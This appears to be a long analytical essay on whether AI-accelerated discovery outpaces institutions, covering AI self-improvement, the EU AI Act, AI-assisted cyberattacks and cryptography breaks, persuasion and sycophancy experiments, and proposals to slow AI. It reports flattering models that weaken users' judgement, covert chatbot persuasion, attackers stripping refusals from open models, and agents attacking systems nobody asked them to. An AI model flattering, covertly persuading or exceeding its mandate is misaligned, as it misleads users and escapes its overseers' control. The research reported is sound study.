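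At the end of November DeepMind's chief executive, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Google had just released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. Kavukcuoglu may have been describing a real change since the October safety report, but frequent releases are weak evidence of one. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) describes the four models as variants that make different trade-offs between speed and depth, so they could share most of their research. Kavukcuoglu also stood to gain from describing rapid progress, whereas the October report would have invited demands for stronger precautions if it had found an acceleration.

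Premise 1 therefore has some support from AI research, which has probably doubled in speed at one company. The century of progress in a decade that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe would require a tenfold acceleration in AI and many other fields.

### Mathematics and the laboratory

AI has sped up discovery most obviously in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each in 2000. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science's September article *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. That is about 880,000 hours of work, as much as 440 people do in a year. Few other sciences could use that much work in four days, because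 they also need physical resources, such as lab space for growing cells in biology.

The 88-hour figure may exclude some human work. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished research with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that research.

Mathematicians can also correct mistakes quickly. The Rundown AI describes a batch of AI-generated results that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others. A theorem published too early does little damage in a day, but the government in the vaccine story could not have withdrawn its virus a day later.

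Immunologist Derya Unutmaz's laboratory had spent months trying to explain a change in human immune cells. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 found the likely mechanism within minutes and suggested an experiment that confirmed it. The AI sped up the reasoning without making the experiment any faster. The case is weak evidence about biology in general, because OpenAI describes its scientific case studies as "curated illustrations" and not a systematic sample.

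Laboratory science has no equivalent of METR's estimate, so premise 1 is much less certain for vaccines than for software and mathematics. If this unevenness lasts, institutions will probably have to deal with dangerous software before large numbers of new organisms.

### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

The slowest government response in the recent record has been to weapons that can select and attack targets without a human decision. In November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. The Science Diplomat reported that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

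The Montreal Protocol also came thirteen years after the scientific warning about CFCs. It required governments to cut production, whereas the Geneva agreement requires them only to keep working on a text.

Diplomats had been discussing the danger from the beginning, so ignorance does not explain the delay. The talks take place under a treaty whose members decide by consensus, which lets a few powerful states that expect the weapons to be useful hold up all the others. The US Defense Department is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone programmes. According to an internal memo reported by DefenseScoop, the command is meant to begin operating by October 2027, about a year before the experts' text is due.

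Autonomous weapons have no special treaty, but the existing laws of war forbid deliberate attacks on civilians whatever weapon an army uses, and governments in the Geneva talks affirmed in 2019 that these laws apply to autonomous weapons. Someone who thinks these laws are adequate could say that the lag is zero. Most critics think they are inadequate, because it may be unclear whom to hold responsible when a machine chooses the wrong target.

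The talks support premise 2 only in part. They show that governments can be very slow to act when rivals would have to give up an advantage, which the history of nuclear weapons had already shown. But the talks began long before AI did much research, so they can't show that AI-driven discovery has made the lag longer.

### European law and American promises

The European Union moved faster, then postponed part of its legislation. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. In November 2022, while legislators were still working on it, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a general-purpose system of a kind the draft barely covered. Legislators added duties for the makers of such models, and the Act became law in August 2024. Bans on a few uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, took effect in February 2025. The duties for general-purpose models followed in August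 2025, and the Commission's power to fine companies that ignore them was due to begin in August 2026.

The main rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess people for loans, were due in August 2026. Those for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, were due in August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the technical standards for complying were not ready.

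European legislators put duties on general-purpose models two years and nine months after ChatGPT appeared, slightly less time than American biologists took to go from their first warning about recombinant DNA to binding guidelines. But with the postponement, the Act's rules on hiring and lending would take effect more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. Legislators had settled what they wanted these rules to achieve long before engineers agreed on how to test for it. The delay was not due to surprise, since those uses of AI were already familiar in 2021.

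The US federal government has relied on promises that companies can make quickly. In September 2026 several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported in December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

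Three months from signature to auditors is very fast compared with the previous cases. The companies did not have to wait for a legislature, but they can abandon a voluntary commitment more easily than they can ignore a law. The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may have to decide for themselves what counts as good enough. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

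Governments have also built expertise faster than they have written laws. Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, within about a year of ChatGPT's release, and the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research into more than 30 advanced systems. But a test protects people only if somebody acts on the result, and outside checks can arrive late even when the checker has excellent access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days later.

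### More cyberattacks with familiar methods

Cyberattacks are the best current evidence that misuse is growing faster than protection. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's account of the warning, attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models, which anyone can download and run, or with illegally resold access to commercial models.

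Japanese figures suggest how large such a rise can be. Nippon.com reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of data breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day. In the spring it received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than seven a day. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but nobody has published the share. Reports can also outnumber attacks, because one break-in at a firm that stores data for hundreds of others can produce hundreds of reports.

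The British agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. The safeguards already existed, but thousands of organisations had not installed updates or protected their passwords properly. A law that made careless firms pay for breaches might have helped, as compensation laws gave American factory owners a reason to prevent accidents, but a faster legislature would not necessarily have made a difference.

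The attacks also show a limit to the refusals that Sekatskaya expects from AI citizens. Attackers who run open models on their own machines can choose one that does not refuse, or modify one so that it stops refusing. If every AI system under the contract refused, that would make an attack harder without preventing it.

### Two quick responses in cryptography

Specialists in cryptography have responded much faster. On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that was a candidate to become a US standard. HAWK was meant to withstand quantum computers, which could break many of the methods now in use, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* says that an AI model working with one researcher found the attack in 60 hours, for about $100,000.

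The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, measured in bits. Reducing a key's strength from 128 bits to 64 cuts the work of breaking it from about 2^128 steps to about 2^64, a factor of about 18 billion billion. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

The designers could withdraw HAWK in a day because nobody was relying on it yet. The competition for new standards exists to find flaws before adoption, and a withdrawal embarrasses the designers a little but leaves other candidates in the running. Here AI found the flaw before HAWK was in use, which supports Sagan's hope that science can supply warnings as fast as it supplies dangers. The case also suggests that how fast people can respond depends heavily on what they arranged beforehand.

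A more serious case followed in December. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods, but said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery and that it concerned algorithms now in use. Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to the newer standards.

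The companies and governments responded before any known harm, and a replacement was ready because the US government had published the first of the newer standards in August 2024. But replacing cryptography means updating an enormous number of programs and devices, some of which nobody still maintains. The US government had previously aimed to complete the change in federal systems by 2035. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which knew about the problem before almost anyone else, don't plan to finish their own switch until the first half of 2027.

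The weaknesses may not stay secret until everyone has switched to new cryptography. If two companies found them separately, a third probably could too, and it might not tell a government first. Messages that someone has already intercepted and stored will also stay encrypted the old way, whatever their senders install later.

### The pacing problem and its usual chart

Marchant and colleagues, who popularised the term "pacing problem" in 2011, identified two causes of institutional lag. The first is that existing laws are based on a fixed picture of technology and fit new inventions badly. The second is that the legislatures, agencies and courts that could update those laws work slowly. The first draft of the AI Act, which contained almost nothing on general-purpose models, is an example of the first cause, and the delay in agreeing technical standards is an example of the second.

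The pacing problem is closely related to the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people could change it cheaply but can't foresee its effects. By the time they know the effects, so many businesses and habits depend on it that changing it is expensive. The dilemma applied to the older cryptography but not to HAWK, because experts found HAWK's flaw while it was still only a candidate.

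*The Moral Check* proposes automatic checks before release to address the pacing problem, so that a system that failed a safety test could not be sold. Such checks could keep pace with development, but they could catch only dangers that somebody had thought to test for. They would also need an authority that could keep them in force when a company or government was in a hurry.

The pacing problem is a more useful idea than the chart usually drawn to illustrate it, which shows technology as an exponential curve and law as a straight line. Technology and law have no common unit, so the point where the two lines cross is arbitrary, even though it looks like the moment when technology escapes control.

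Suppose technology starts at 1 and doubles every year, while law starts at 10 and gains 10 points a year. Technology overtakes law just after year six. If technology is instead measured in units ten times as large, it starts at 0.1 and overtakes law just after year ten, even though only the unit has changed.

Steady doubling eventually overtakes any straight line, whatever the units, but whether technology appears to double depends on the scale. METR found in 2025 that the length of tasks AI could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On the capabilities index that METR used at Anthropic, earlier progress looks more like a straight line, and the recent acceleration looks like a steeper one. Both measures reflect real improvement, but neither shows how much more law people need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving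 rapidly* that the improvement is also getting harder to measure.

The straight line for law is even harder to justify. Counting laws would be misleading, because a single waiting period could cover a thousand inventions while a long statute might have no effect for years. Law also tends to change in jumps, as it did with workers' compensation in the United States. A line fitted to the years before 1910 would have been flat and would have predicted no state laws.

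### Measuring technology and safeguards in the same unit

Time is a unit that technology and institutions share. For each dangerous capability, researchers could record three dates:

- *D*, when someone first demonstrates the capability
- *A*, when people outside a few well-guarded laboratories can use it
- *S*, when an adequate safeguard protects most of those at risk

The time from *D* to *S* is the institutional lag. The time from *A* to *S* is the period of exposure, which matters more for safety. If the safeguard comes before wide access, there is no period of exposure, even if the government worked slowly.

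Suppose a capability takes 18 months to spread and the safeguard against it takes 24 months to put in place, so people are exposed for six months. If AI cuts the time to spread to six months and the safeguard still takes 24, exposure rises to 18 months. If institutions also speed up and need only 12 months, exposure returns to six, even though institutions became only twice as fast while technology became three times as fast. People would still be worse off overall if three times as many capabilities arrived each year. A useful record would therefore include both how long each exposure lasts and how many are under way at once.

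Applied to the recent cases, the measure gives very uneven results.

| Case | Start of the clock | Response | Time | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK | Attack published, July 2026 | Designers withdrew it | 1 day | Complete, since nobody was using it |
| Cryptography now in use | Announcement, December 2026 | Two AI companies switch by mid-2027 | Under 7 months | Only those companies |
| General-purpose AI | ChatGPT, November 2022 | EU duties from August 2025 | 2 years 9 months | Partial, and only in the EU |
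| AI in hiring and lending | Proposal for EU law, April 2021 | Main EU rules, by December 2027 if postponed | Up to 6 years 8 months | Not yet in force if postponed |
| Autonomous weapons | Start of talks, 2013 | Draft text due in late 2028 | About 15 years | None from the draft itself |

The starting points are not strictly comparable. The time for the December weaknesses should be measured from when an AI first found them, but the companies have not published that date. The times also can't be averaged, because the responses range from a complete solution to a document that governments may reject.

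Researchers could reduce these problems by defining "adequate" in advance, so that nobody could later change the definition to make a government look fast or slow. For cryptography, it might mean that 90% of traffic between browsers and large websites uses the new standards. For cyberattacks, it might mean that 90% of hospitals install urgent updates within a week. Researchers should also record the share protected every month, since a safeguard that covers 80% of hospitals after a month and 90% after two years is much better than one that covers none until the end of the two years.

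The list of capabilities should also be fixed in advance, perhaps by a panel that names ten new ones every January. If premise 2 is right, exposure will lengthen from one year's list to the next. If exposure stays the same or shortens while discoveries speed up, institutions are keeping pace, at least for individual capabilities.

Even then, averaging only the finished cases could hide the lag. Suppose that three years after the panel draws up a list, four of its ten capabilities have adequate safeguards, which took a year each on average. The average lag for those four is one year, but the other six have already waited three. Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and they count each of those patients as having survived at least that long. By that method, the median lag for the ten capabilities is more than three years. The easy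 problems are solved first, so early results will nearly always make the institutions look faster than they are. Of the five cases in the table, only HAWK's is finished.

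## Experiments on whether AI improves or weakens human judgement

A hopeful reply to the argument is that AI could speed up moral and political learning along with technology. In the vaccine story, the AI that designed the virus could also have helped the minister picture an epidemic abroad, told her what to ask, and helped ten governments agree on a common rule within a week. Nobody would need to take a drug to become more moral, and people would still make the decisions instead of leaving them to a superintelligence. If this worked well enough, premise 2 would be false, because maturity would grow about as fast as power.

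In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) call a version of this a core hope for managing the risks of AI. They think success may depend on how early AI becomes good at such work relative to when it becomes capable of serious harm.

AI might improve people's own judgement, or its judgement might be good enough for people to use. Researchers have tested both possibilities, mostly in experiments lasting between a few minutes and a few weeks.

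### An AI mediator

The best-known evidence for improvement comes from the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It uses two language models to mediate between people who disagree. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question such as the minimum wage. One model drafts statements that the whole group might accept, and the other predicts how strongly each member would endorse each draft. The members criticise the most promising statement, and the models revise it. According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), 5,734 UK residents took part in April and May 2023.

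For comparison, human mediators also wrote statements for the groups. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements, which included dissenting views as well as the majority's. That is a modest lead, since 50% would mean no preference. The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the result doesn't show that people would prefer the AI's statements to a professional mediator's.

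A group can like a statement without having become any wiser. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains that the "common ground" the Habermas Machine is meant to find consists of propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing them deeply. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the system only helps people who are already informed, and that informing people would require building separate tools. A cabinet that had skipped the chapter on untested dangers could use the system to agree on releasing the vaccine, without including the people abroad whom the vaccine would kill.

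Some critics think agreement is the wrong target. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not want deliberation to aim at consensus. It also cites Oleart and Palomo Hernández, who fear that such tools take the politics out of political conflicts. This worry is serious when one side would lose under any honest settlement, because a carefully worded statement might hide the loss.

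AI mediation may not be much faster for the people involved, either. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that an AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. The paper explores AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. These would save people time, but their deliberation would not change the opinions of the people they represent.

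*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would run it, especially if they already distrusted AI. Suppose sceptics make up 40% of the public but are half as likely as others to join. They would then be only 25% of the participants, and a statement that pleased nearly every participant could be unpopular with the wider public.

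### Flattering advice

Many people already ask AI for advice about their own lives, and the advice may be what they want to hear. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 AI models and found that they endorsed what users had done about 50% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they are to blame. Readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong in all of them, but the models replied that the writer was not in the wrong in an average of 51% of cases.

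Cheng and colleagues then measured the effect of such advice. They asked 800 people to recall a real quarrel and discuss it for eight rounds with an AI, randomly assigning each person one that took their side or one that did not. On a seven-point scale, people whose AI took their side rated themselves about one point more in the right than the others did. They were also about half a point (10%) less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in an experiment where 804 people read about somebody else's quarrel and imagined it was their own. Those who got a flattering reply were 28% less willing to repair the relationship.

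The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel, which may explain the result. A minister who consulted such an AI about the vaccine might read much about her own voters and little about the neighbouring country.

Everyone in these experiments received a response from an AI, so the results can't show whether flattery made people worse than they would have been without advice, or whether the franker AI made them better. If the franker AI did make them better, the experiments support the hopeful reply. Cheng and colleagues also measured people's intentions straight after the conversation, and some who meant to apologise may never have done so.

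Less encouragingly, the participants rated the flattering replies as higher in quality, trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains its AI on users' ratings will therefore tend to make it more flattering. Engineers can probably reduce the problem. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported that AI agents had found training methods that reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour, including flattery, in small models. But a company that used such methods might lose customers to one that did not.

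### Persuasion in the laboratory and in daily life

AI can also change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the proposals, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

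| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount.

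The AI won largely by supplying more information. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for charity.

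Whether this weakens judgement depends on what the AI argues for. In these experiments, the AI argued for whichever proposal the researchers gave it, so its success didn't show that a proposal was good. The same skill could help a careful scientist stop the vaccine or help its manufacturer hurry it through. Limiting the length of each side's messages might make a debate fairer, since the AI's advantage depended on writing more.

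Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to have these conversations, whereas most people using a chatbot at home have no reason to sit through a political argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in more ordinary conditions. They recruited registered voters in three American states to use a chatbot they had built, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used a chatbot that did not do this. One of those two groups finished with a single conversation in which an AI openly argued against each user's opinion.

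Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On whether to pay everyone $1,500 a month, those shifts amount to 1 and 21 percentage points respectively. The 95% confidence interval for the 1-point shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so covert persuasion may have changed no votes.

One reason is that the subject seldom came up. Velez and colleagues paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week, but over eight weeks an average of only two or three of each person's conversations mentioned universal basic income. Forty per cent of the group never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site. But this can't be the whole explanation. If covert persuasion affected only the 60% who encountered it, it moved them by 0.034 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.057 standard deviations.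 That is still only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, so a passing remark seems to persuade much less than a sustained argument.

This result is reassuring for anyone worried about secret manipulation, though Velez and colleagues tested only one issue. They chose it partly because few Americans have firm opinions about it, which should have made persuasion easier. But the result also counts against the hopeful reply. A chatbot that occasionally reminded voters about foreigners and future generations during conversations about holidays and tax returns would probably change them just as little. An open conversation might change them a lot, but only if they wanted to have one.

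Some of the effect of a longer conversation can last. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues asked participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented it favourably to some and in a balanced way to others. The favourable version shifted opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

### AI's own judgement

Even if AI can't make people wiser, they could still take advice from an AI that judges well. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI can recognise good research on AI safety. Ten researchers scored AI-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test then used 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was confident that one was clearly better. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the same proposal as the researcher 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and Baig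 and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree 77% of the time.

Fable 5's score of 60% could be partly luck. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if all of them had guessed independently, at least one would have had a nearly even chance of scoring about 60%. However, Fable 5 scored 48% when it reasoned briefly and 60% when it reasoned at length, which suggests some real ability. None of the other 18 models did clearly better than guessing, not even GPT-5.6 Sol, which was among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

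The models made some simple mistakes. Baig and colleagues found that reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that answered the original question directly, despite instructions not to. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that people had only about ten minutes per proposal and the models could not search the web, so neither could form a considered opinion. If so, the test compares first impressions and might reveal little about what a model could do with more time and access to sources.

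Models have shown similar weaknesses on longer assignments. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared proposals that six models wrote using only scientific literature from before 2026 with papers that people published that year. Experts who did not know which were which rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in their chance of success. This is a problem for a minister who isn't a scientist, because she can recognise good presentation but can't judge whether a proposal is likely to succeed.

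Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI ability. In research tasks, models often settled for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the most important findings. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) gives his opinion in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra has "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom", by which he mainly means that it solves very hard problems but often misunderstands what the user wanted.

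All this evidence is about judgement in research and office work, and an AI could be good at both and still give terrible moral advice. The evidence is still relevant to the vaccine decision, because whoever makes it also has to tell a sound plan from one that is only well written.

### Why judgement may improve more slowly than technical skill

AI's judgement has improved very quickly on questions that an experiment can soon settle. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts eight problems in AI research. They decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate AI wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a score equivalent to matching the best expert's results in less than half the computing time (an estimated 2.3-fold advantage, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about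 every three months since December 2025.

Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems whose results were quick and easy to check. Even on these, the quality of the models' final answers, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled only about every 15 months, without accelerating. Chen and colleagues' agents also worked on failures that existing tests could measure, and the agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

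Cooper and colleagues attribute the contrast to how developers train AI. Training depends on plentiful data and reliable feedback, so models tend to be worse at tasks whose answers nobody can verify by experiment or mathematics, such as judging whether a proposed treaty would prevent a war in 2040.

Developers can ask experts instead, but experts often disagree. Before any discussion, the researchers who scored the proposals for *TASTE* agreed with one another only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Agreement reached 68% only for judgements made with strong confidence after discussion. When judgements of all confidence levels were combined, agreement was no higher after discussion than before.

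The cost of such disagreement is easy to work out if each question has a right answer and experts make their mistakes independently. Let *q* be the chance that an expert is right. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of

*q*² + (1 − *q*)²

An agreement rate of 53% implies that *q* is about 62%. A developer would then have to ask more than 40 such experts about every question for the majority to be right 95% of the time. At an agreement rate of 68%, *q* is 80%, and seven experts are enough. Feedback on questions of judgement can therefore cost far more than feedback on mathematics, and it can be worth paying experts to take longer to reach agreement.

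Adding experts may not help with moral questions. If a panel splits evenly on whether a government may put its own citizens first, asking a thousand more people will measure the disagreement more precisely without settling it. A developer could train an AI to agree with one side, but the other side would have no reason to see the result as an improvement.

These difficulties slow progress but don't necessarily stop it. Cooper and colleagues' own index combines three tests of reasoning about questions that experiments can't easily settle, such as those in philosophy and the risks of AI. Scores have risen fairly steadily since late 2024. The best model in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. They estimate that a perfect model would score about 91, because the human ratings behind the index are inconsistent. The largest part of the index measures how well a model's ratings of arguments match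 those of human experts. Cooper rated nearly all the arguments herself, so a rising score partly means that models' ratings are moving closer to hers. Opus 5 also scored near chance on *TASTE*, so progress in one kind of judgement does not guarantee progress in another.

### From individuals to institutions

Political decisions pass through committees, parties and courts, which can correct one person's mistake or spread it. Experiments on individuals don't measure this effect. Suppose a committee of nine votes on whether a vaccine is safe, and each member has a 60% chance of being right. If they make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 73% of the time. Suppose AI advice then raises each member's chance to 70%. If their mistakes remain independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But if all nine follow the same AI, they are right or wrong together, and the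 committee is right only 70% of the time, slightly less often than without the AI, even though each member's judgement has improved.

Institutions can also make bad advice less harmful. A flattering AI might convince a minister that she has nothing to apologise for, but she would still have to face the opposition, journalists and perhaps a judge. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, each participant heard from one persuader, and nobody argued the other side. If both sides in an election had equally good AI, their efforts might largely cancel out, but if only one side had it, an advantage of a few points could decide a close vote.

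Participants in an experiment also can't choose their adviser, whereas politicians can and, if they are like Cheng and colleagues' participants, will prefer one that flatters them. The groups that used the Habermas Machine had no power to pass a law, so people who expected to lose from an agreement had no reason to obstruct it or hire a lobbyist.

A better test would randomise institutions instead of people. For example, researchers could give an AI mediator to 100 of 200 town councils and record how long each council took to adopt new rules and how often it had to reverse them within five years. This would measure institutional lag directly, but only in local government, which doesn't have to deal with hostile foreign powers. By the end of the trial, the councils would probably be using very different AI.

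## Proposals to slow technology or strengthen institutions, and who supports them

AI advice may not improve institutions before they have to deal with AI's inventions. People could instead slow technology down, try to develop protective inventions before dangerous ones, or prepare institutions in advance. Most recent proposals would slow technology down, and nearly all of these would slow AI itself rather than the vaccines and weapons it might help design.

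### From a pause to a treaty

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk. No major laboratory paused, and Musk announced his own AI company that July.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he wants to slow AI down, partly because it has begun to speed up its own development and partly because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models were too weak to deceive anyone or attack anything in an organised way, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two of safety research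 could now greatly reduce the risk, though *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable.

Tens of thousands of others, however, signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. Unlike a six-month pause, which would end even if no one had learned anything, the ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", as well as strong public support.

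Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that would ban the development of superintelligence, perhaps for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing AI.

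Inspectors could enforce this because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Any site with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be monitored. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations, but only a week to reach 10^22.

Better algorithms would weaken the treaty's limit on training computation. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computing power needed for a given performance falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a model trained at the treaty's limit could match a 10^26 model in a little over four years. In *backslashN's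 Shortform* (2026), a forum user calls the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring chips. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research into better algorithms and look for violations through interviews and whistleblowers, though these violations are harder to find than a warehouse full of chips.

Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would mean giving up some benefits of AI and the American lead, might expose secrets to inspectors, and would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. People can also die because of delay; Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

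### Whether a country can afford to slow down

President Trump opposes slowing AI because he fears that China would gain an advantage. Scher and colleagues agree that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. With a pact between the two countries, it might take a couple of years for somebody else to catch up.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) replies that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they learn from American models and could steal American algorithms. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) adds that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China.

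That advantage could support a fairly strict limit. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they use their computing power, let an auditor check the figures, and devote less of it to making AI more capable. If American companies used only 15% of their computing power to make AI more capable, they would still be using 1.35 times as much as China has for all purposes. But rival American companies would split that 15% among themselves, while the Chinese government might combine its companies' resources. The argument also supports a delay of a year or two better than a halt lasting decades, during which China could build more chips.

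Larsen and Dean's plan might speed up other technologies at first. In their illustration, a company cuts capability research from 64% of its computing power to 19% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. Customers would then have more than two and a half times as much computing power, and some might use it to design vaccines. Slowing AI's improvement is a different aim from slowing the inventions AI produces, and the same distinction applied to the contract terms that limit what AI systems may do.

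### What a speed limit would measure

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. They included Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Companies that want to slow down together need a way to measure each company's progress.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests that companies agree not to go below a certain pretraining loss until they have reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Developers record it after the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

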